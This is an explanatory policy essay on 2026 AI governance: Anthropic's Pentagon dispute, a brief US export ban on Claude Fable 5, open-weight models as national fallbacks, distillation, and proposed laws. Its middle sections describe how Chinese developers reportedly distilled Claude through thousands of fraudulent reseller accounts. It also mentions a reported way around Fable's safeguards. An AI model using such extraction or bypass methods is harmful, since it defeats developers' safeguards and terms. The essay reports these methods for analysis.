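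Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked.

The National Law Review suggests that the ruling could apply to any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or send out updates. If so, it would affect closed developers more than publishers of open weights, who can't cut off or update a copy the Pentagon already holds. But refusals trained into an open model might still count as manipulation.

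On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposed companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raised no broad legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

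Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but the courts disagreed about how much further it could go in excluding a company that refuses. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the government's position on grounds of accountability, arguing that a company may decline military business but shouldn't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic replied that it had never sought a say in particular operations and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

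### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal probably did little to stop the military from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had new suppliers within hours, under terms that allow any lawful use. There is no public evidence on whether the military has since used AI for either purpose. If it hasn't, the reason might be the law or the models' poor reliability rather than anything Anthropic did.

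The refusal had a larger effect on public debate, turning an obscure clause in a procurement contract into national news. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, according to Anthropic, and the app became the most popular AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. OpenAI had to explain its own limits publicly. Former military leaders, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed arguments supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

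Its effect on the law has been mixed. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the next developer that refuses a military use will know that the government can exclude it without having to prove bad intent. Exclusion could be expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. But its overall business seems to have suffered little. The D.C. Circuit noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

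None of these effects depended on whether the Pentagon could find a substitute. An open model as good as Claude would have made the refusal even less effective in practice, but Anthropic could still have sued and the public could still have taken sides. So even if governments can always switch to another model, refusals may still influence them through courts, voters and employees.

### Eighteen days without Fable

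On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that this was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

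The government's letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had examined the report that it thought had prompted the order. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do.

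The controls lasted 18 days, according to Compliance Week. Mythos returned first, for approved American organisations. A letter of 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. International users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with stricter safeguards.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, customers, including those who used the models through large cloud platforms, lost access without notice and mostly without any right to compensation. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that three days later, roughly 100 security leaders signed a letter demanding that the government reverse the ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders.

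The immediate damage was probably modest, though. Some businesses had already built Fable into their working systems, but few could have depended on it heavily after three days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could go back to the one they had used the week before.

A short ban gives customers little reason to move to an open model that they haven't already set up. Suppose a service is worth 100 a day to a company with Fable, 95 with an older Claude model and 85 with an open one, and that the open model takes 14 days to set up. The company's loss depends on its fallback and on how long the ban lasts:

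| Fallback | Loss over 18 days | Loss over a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 36,500 |
| Open model, not yet set up | 1,460 | 6,665 |
| Open model, already running | 270 | 5,475 |
| Older Claude model | 90 | 1,825 |

If the company has not yet set up an open model, switching to one avoids less than a fifth of the loss from an 18-day ban, but more than four-fifths of the loss from a year-long ban. The older Claude model is the best fallback in both cases, but a customer can't count on it because the government could have included it in the order too.

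There is little evidence that many users switched to open models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the ban, which it cited as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 percent, but share prices reflect what investors expect customers to do, and Z.ai's fell by about as much in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, writes that European and Asian customers are now looking for "less erratic sources", but gives no figures. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says only that countries may turn to Chinese AI.

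Closed American developers lost a large share of the tokens on OpenRouter between January and July. Several new open models and price changes also came in that period, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the 18-day ban in June.

Governments may respond more slowly and for longer than companies. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Even if no ministry moved to an open model in June, the ban could affect what ministries buy when their current contracts end.

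### When a control stops working

The US can keep foreigners from using an American model, but that achieves little if they can get an equally good one elsewhere. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a product has "foreign availability" if buyers can actually obtain something of comparable quality from outside the US, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

Open-weight models from China easily meet most of this test's requirements. They come from outside the US and copies cost almost nothing, although the chips to run them are scarce. They didn't meet the remaining requirement, comparable quality, in mid-June, when GLM-5.2 was about six months behind by CAISI's tests.

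Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 made the order look arbitrary, but didn't show that a broader one would fail. GPT-5.5 was widely available abroad, but it came from an American company, so the Commerce Department could have restricted it too.

The Biden administration had tried to deal with foreign availability in its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. It did not restrict published weights, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training exceeded the threshold.

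Under that exemption, the restrictions would have covered only closed models more capable than the best open model. Each improvement in open models would therefore have freed some closed models from control. A Chinese company could have ended the control on an American model by publishing a better open one.

If the June order had stayed in force with the same exemption, it would have stopped applying to Fable 5 by 4 November at the latest, after at most 145 days, judging by the index that Raschka used. That day, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on that index. A test of long or unfamiliar tasks might have kept Fable 5 under control for longer, because open models trail by more on those. Officials would have had to choose a test, and developers on both sides would have had reason to dispute the choice.

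The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The administration kept the underlying legal powers and used them in June 2026 without publishing any criteria.

In the 1990s the US restricted exports of strong encryption, but the methods were easy to copy and spread through academic papers and free software. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls on AI models might fail the same way, but argue that such controls can still do harm in the meantime, because a country locked out for months while AI improves quickly falls behind in its defences.

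### Open weights as a hedge for states

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that countries without their own frontier developer should keep open-weight models ready in case they lose access to closed ones. The US and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Other countries depend on foreign companies, which have to obey their own governments.

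Few countries can train their own frontier model to avoid this. The cost of the final training run for such models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Britain has strong researchers and has invested heavily in public computing, but a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as its Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts.

Running an open model is far cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could build the computing infrastructure to run capable models for its government and critical services for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost single-digit millions. They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Operators should store the weights themselves,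 have enough hardware to run them and regularly practise switching to them, so that a sudden cutoff would leave them with a weaker model instead of none.

A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave similar advice, telling national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want this after the dispute with Anthropic.

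However, the fallback has to be good enough for the work. Much of cyber defence, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need the best model. But a trailing model gives a country what the paper calls "a floor, not parity", since attackers may have a better one.

Hardware is another limit. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. About six can hold its weights, so the recommendation is presumably meant for serving many users at a reasonable speed. At $6 an hour each, 64 accelerators cost about $3.4 million a year. A national government can afford that, but most towns and hospitals can't and would have to share the hardware.

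Countries also need foreign chips. According to figures from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, about 70 percent of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that moves from an American model to a Chinese open one may therefore still run it on American hardware. The US could stop selling that country new accelerators, but disabling the ones already installed would be much harder. An open model protects such a country against a sudden cutoff, but less well against a long one in which its hardware ages and it can't add more.

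A country that relies on Chinese open models also depends on US and Chinese policy. The US was considering restrictions on Chinese models in July, and China could stop its companies from publishing future ones, for instance after someone used such a model against Chinese interests. The paper therefore favors stored weights over a hosted service, which either government might be able to shut down.

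Their argument relies heavily on the events of June 2026, and one 18-day ban isn't much evidence of what the US will do in future. They concede this, but expect governments to reuse a power once it has been shown to work. American developers have a strong reason to lobby against another ban because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, although that revenue didn't prevent the first ban.

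The history of satellite navigation suggests that countries may pay for a substitute even if the US never cuts them off again. The US deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Open weights make a similar precaution much cheaper for AI, at least for countries that can accept a model some months behind the best.

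## Whether capable open models will keep being published

A country that stores an open model's weights can keep running the model, but it won't improve. Raschka measured a lag of 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in November 2026. If nobody published anything stronger, that lag would grow to 429 days within a year. Open models therefore limit closed developers only while someone keeps publishing strong ones. That depends on how much open developers can learn from closed models, whether publishing pays, and what governments allow.

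### How one model learns from another

To distil a model, developers have a strong "teacher" model answer many questions and train a weaker "student" to give the same answers. A developer that owns both models can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible answers. An outsider who queries a closed model usually sees only the text of its answers, and often only a summary of its reasoning.

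A model can still learn a lot cheaply from another model's text alone. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, the answers would have cost $1,500 if each ran to 5,000 tokens.

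Much of the saving comes from not having to search for good solutions. In reinforcement learning, the student has to find them by trial and error. If it succeeds with probability *p* and each attempt costs *c*ₛ, one correct solution costs *c*ₛ/*p* on average. A teacher that nearly always succeeds supplies one for the price of a single answer, *c*ₜ. Using the teacher is cheaper if

*p* < *c*ₛ / *c*ₜ

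Suppose an attempt takes 20,000 tokens. On a fully busy rented server, the student model costs $2.70 per million tokens, or about 5 cents per attempt. An answer of the same length from Claude Opus costs 50 cents. If the student solves the task once in 200 attempts, each solution it finds costs about $11, or 22 times as much as an answer from Opus. If it succeeds half the time, each solution costs 11 cents, which is less than the Opus answer. The two cost the same when the student succeeds about once in nine attempts.

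Distillation therefore helps most with tasks the student can barely do, and becomes less useful as the student catches up. It also can't supply answers the teacher can't produce, so it is better for following the frontier than for passing it. It doesn't replace the first stage of training, which gives the student its general knowledge and takes a lot of computing power.

### What Anthropic and the White House allege

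Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The table's last column is an estimate that assumes 2,000 output tokens per exchange at the Opus price of $25 per million.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Estimated cost of the answers |
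|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading other answers | $7,500 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, operating a computer | $170,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | $650,000 |

Even if the true costs were several times higher, they would be tiny next to the billions needed to train a new frontier model.

DeepSeek's accounts gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have produced them. They also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and rewrite questions about dissidents and party leaders so that Chinese censors would accept them. Anthropic linked other accounts to Moonshot partly by matching request data to the public profiles of the company's senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and it moved nearly half its traffic to that model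 within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. A regional ban evidently hinders a well-funded AI laboratory much less than it hinders an ordinary company in Shanghai.

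None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's evidence, which is mostly internet addresses and account records. But the allegations are specific, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms.

The White House made a similar accusation in July. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), a senior official said Moonshot had secretly used Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Because of the June export order, Fable had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. That might have been long enough for a last round of training, but hardly for building the underlying 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot could, however, have been learning from older Claude models for much longer.

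At a meeting in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. According to The Straits Times, they said they were open to acting against the theft of intellectual property but promised nothing concrete. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. It can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, but the terms are hard to enforce against a company in another country that used a false name.

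### If closed developers cut off the lessons

A closed developer can delay its imitators by limiting who may use its model. Let *R* be the number of months for which the developer restricts a new model to trusted customers, *d* the months open developers need to match it once they can query it, and *s* the months they would need without querying it at all. Then

lag = the smaller of *R* + *d* and *s*

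If open developers need three months to match a closed model when they can use it as a teacher, and eight months when they can't, putting it on general sale immediately leaves them three months behind. Restricting it for four months first leaves them seven months behind. Restricting it for more than five months adds no further delay, because they can match it on their own in eight. The closed developer also gives up most of its sales during the restriction.

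People disagree about how far apart *s* and *d* are. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July, Dario Amodei estimated that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones but not level with them.

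The February figures are inconclusive. Moonshot had about a quarter as many exchanges with Claude as MiniMax did, yet later published the strongest open model. The counts include only the exchanges Anthropic detected, and a small set of well-chosen answers may improve a model more than a large set.

GLM-5.3 is better evidence that open developers can do without a particular teacher model. It came close to Claude Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in Chrome, although only approved organisations had been able to use Mythos Preview. Z.ai might have trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale and also strong at hacking. Restricting one model does little to hold back open developers if a rival sells access to an equally good teacher.

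Closed developers have started to make distillation harder. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October. One, called "preserved thinking", limits users' ability to alter a conversation's history, which can be used to draw out the model's reasoning. This may inconvenience honest customers too, since some software edits the history to shorten a long conversation. Anthropic also shares signs of distillation with other AI companies and cloud providers. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect this kind of cooperation from antitrust law, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

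It is too early to see the effect of the new defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that the defences, combined with tighter chip controls, could increase Chinese models' lag to about nine months. It notes that Claude Fable 5.2 now leads K3.1 Pro by 65 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But Artificial Analysis had just added tests to the index on which Chinese models do worse, so the wider gap is weak evidence about distillation.

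If the defences work, gatekeeping will partly reinforce itself, because each restriction weakens the open models that refused customers would turn to. But refusals also send customers and revenue to open developers.

### Why companies give models away

Publishing weights normally reduces a developer's sales, because competition among companies hosting the model pushes its price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute notes. The developer therefore needs to benefit in some other way.

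Some companies that publish model weights can profit from doing so because they also sell the computing or chips needed to run the models. Suppose a closed model would earn a cloud company $100 million a year in profit. If the company publishes the weights, its profit from the model itself falls to $20 million, but new users rent another $400 million of computing from it at a 25 percent margin, which adds $100 million in profit. The company earns $20 million more than it would have by keeping the model closed. A developer without data centres would lose $80 million by publishing the weights. This reasoning applies to Amazon, which published Ergo in December, and to Nvidia, which sells chips across the industry.

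*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyzes a two-period game in which an established developer chooses how open to make its model. The other players are a company that adapts the model for customers and a rival developer that enters later. Greater openness lets the rival learn more from the model. But openness also encourages use, and experience from that use makes the model cheaper to adapt in the second period, an advantage the paper calls a data flywheel.

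The developer prefers to be more open when the flywheel is weak or very strong, and less open in between. The likely reason is that a weak flywheel gives the developer little lasting advantage to protect, while a very strong one keeps the rival behind no matter what it learns. In the middle, what the rival learns can decide who wins, so the developer shares less. The paper concludes that laws requiring transparency can backfire for the same reason, because a developer that has to share may invest less in its model.

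Several companies published the weights of some models in 2026 and kept others closed. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of weights, released Muse Spark in April as a closed model. In August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that can run on a personal device. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has offered some of its largest, including Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. The open models from OpenAI and Amazon, GPT-OSS and Ergo, both trailed the best closed models. These companies seem most willing to publish models they couldn't charge much for.

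Licences can also restrict who may use a published model. Meta's licence for Llama 4 limits use by very large companies, and it gives companies based in the European Union no right to use the models, which handle images as well as text. Users there can still get the files easily, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to build on a model it has no legal right to use.

Moonshot is the main exception, since it published K3.1 Pro when that was its strongest model. It first kept the model exclusive to its own service for a while, which let it charge early customers without competition from other hosts. Publishing may also have lost it little revenue, because it was short of computing capacity and couldn't have served some of the customers who went to other hosts. Foreign companies that won't send their data to China may still use a Chinese model on an American host.

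These motives could weaken if Moonshot gets more chips or overtakes the closed developers, because it would then have more to sell. Rising training costs will probably weaken them too, since a company that spends far more on a model needs a larger benefit from publishing it. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, up to several times the size of K3.

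American companies publish open-weight models irregularly, which makes it hard for users to plan. The Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories seeking antitrust protection for their cooperation on security be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. The laboratories currently keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Publishing the weights would make distillation easier, since anyone who has them can see the output probabilities that a closed service hides. The scheme would help users who need a fixed level of capability the most, and those competing with customers of the newest closed models the least.

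### What Beijing could change

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, September 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, everyone could keep the weights already released, but progress would depend on other publishers such as Amazon, whose Ergo model trails K3.1 Pro by about 12 weeks.

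On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of its most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover restricted models deployed overseas but not access through an API, where the model stays on the provider's servers. If Beijing applied the controls strictly, Chinese developers could still sell foreigners API access to these models but couldn't give them the weights. Foreign users would then need a Chinese company's continuing consent to use the models, just as they now need Anthropic's or OpenAI's consent to use theirs.

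It is uncertain exactly which models the controls would cover. The Straits Times, which carried Bloomberg's report, says they would apply to models trained on "important data" that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top 10. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) instead treats training on such data, size, ranking and the use of more than about 10²⁶ training calculations as separate grounds for control. If the first account is right, a developer could avoid the controls by leaving the sensitive data out, but if the second is right, K3's size alone would bring it within them.

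A standard approximation shows how high the threshold for calculations is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Training therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the compute limit. Later models need more compute, but the limits on size and ranking would probably apply to a leading open model before the compute limit did.

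The draft makes generous exceptions for open technology. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the controls would not cover technology that is already public, and companies that register would automatically get licences for exports for open-source development. China introduced a temporary registration requirement on the day it published the draft. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days later, so the requirement didn't prevent at least one major release.

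Even an automatic licence gives officials a process they could later tighten. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now. As a precedent, China added algorithms to its list of controlled exports in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

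China's leaders have reasons both to support open models and to restrict them. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and also for AI to be secure and controllable (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster concluded in August that Beijing hadn't decided how to balance the two. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad and make Chinese factories cheaper to automate. But the Commerce Ministry now worries that criminals or hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro, which is consistent with that worry, although no evidence shows that the government asked it to.

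### What Washington considered and what it did

After Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026, American officials reportedly considered whether to bar US companies from using Chinese open models and whether to sanction Chinese developers accused of distillation. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations, would be "on the table" where distillation amounted to theft.

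NVIDIA's open letter came out the next day. Besides making the case for defenders, it asked Washington not to treat distillation in general as theft, because developers routinely use it to improve and test their models. It suggested dealing with unlawful copying through narrower legal and commercial measures. It also asked for more computing power for startups and researchers and for public investment in shared training data and testing tools, which would help new publishers enter.

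A later version of NVIDIA's letter has more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. Closed developers risked little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything. Anthropic didn't sign. White House AI adviser David Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

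In his reply of 27 July, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed a ban. He argued that criminals and terrorists, unlike law-abiding American businesses, would be unlikely to obey one. He added that a ban wouldn't prevent what he fears most, an authoritarian government with AI more powerful than America's, because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret.

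He proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He responded to the charge of self-interest by conceding that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

Amodei opposes a ban on open models, even though one would help Anthropic, which counts in his favour. This doesn't fully answer the charge of self-interest, because the measures he does support would also weaken Anthropic's competitors. Chip controls and action on distillation would slow the Chinese companies that publish most of the best open models, and mandatory tests could stop some releases. Amodei has argued for these policies for years and may well be right about the danger, but they could reduce the supply of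 strong open models even without a ban.

According to Zhou, by mid-October the US executive branch had neither put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. It acted on chips instead. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including the data-centre operator Megaspeed, which faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

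These measures may already be slowing open models. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at certain chokepoints. Access to chips is an obvious example.

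### Bills in Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is the House bill most directly about publication. It was introduced on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). Its sponsor's office reports that it passed an Energy & Commerce subcommittee in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The table compares it with other bills, using details from MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

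| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Have the Commerce Department promote American open models and report on the risks of foreign ones | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September |
| CHINA FIREWALL Act | Keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and out of software that agencies buy | Introduced 1 October |
| American AI Security Act | Require a National Security Agency (NSA) review before the release of powerful models | Introduced 10 November |
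| AI Kill Switch Act | Require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down | Introduced 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Require published risk plans, incident reports and outside review | Introduced 23 July; one sponsor is rewriting it |

After the subcommittee vote, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act still needed to pass the full committee, the House and the Senate. It would find and remove barriers to using American models, but that doesn't guarantee anyone will train a strong one. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democratic leaders have promised to act on AI but haven't decided how.

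The CHINA FIREWALL Act would reduce demand for Chinese open models without stopping anyone from publishing them. It could also affect American products built on those models. For example, agencies might have to stop buying Cursor's Composer because it started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Two other bills deal with distillation. The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key features of closed American models. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, would have NIST, the government's standards institute, work with companies on voluntary ways to detect and prevent distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Voluntary standards would mostly help closed developers do together what Anthropic already does.

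### What mandatory testing would mean for open weights

Federal testing was still voluntary in late 2026. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government early access to their models for up to 30 days. The order states that this doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

A compulsory test could affect open and closed models very differently even under the same rules. A closed developer whose model gives dangerous answers about biology can add a filter. Since users can strip the safeguards from an open model, testers would have to judge it by what it can do without them.

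The publisher might then have to remove the dangerous capability from the model itself. Moonshot tried something like this when it left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which aims to confine certain knowledge to parts of the model that a developer can leave out. If such methods work, publishers could pass strict tests and still release models that are good at ordinary tasks, but those models would be less useful to security defenders.

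Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed the deadline. The delay would affect American open and closed releases alike, and would help a foreign publisher that ignored the rule. If every American model had waited 60 days, Fable 5.1 would have appeared on 31 October, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro would have been four days behind instead of 64. But if Moonshot needed Fable 5.1's answers to train K3.1 Pro, the delay would have held it back too. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons.

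The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't stop most developers from publishing open models, even though nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. It would apply only to a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering it to others. Companies that give their weights away rarely earn that much from them. Moonshot's entire recurring revenue, for example, was about $300 million a year in June. A large cloud company could reach the revenue threshold by selling access to an open model, but it could switch off its own service. The bill doesn't make clear whether the original developer would be responsible for everyone else's copies.

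The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights and basic information about the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Kimi K2 was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below that threshold, but a model with three times as many active parameters and twice as much training data would exceed it.

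The act let the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026, including by ordering a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawal would stop European hosts from offering the model and keep most companies from using it, but couldn't erase copies that people had already downloaded. A developer outside Europe might also decide that compliance isn't worth the trouble and exclude European users in its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4. Europeans would then have fewer open models to turn to when an American company refused them, even if the restricted models remained available everywhere else.
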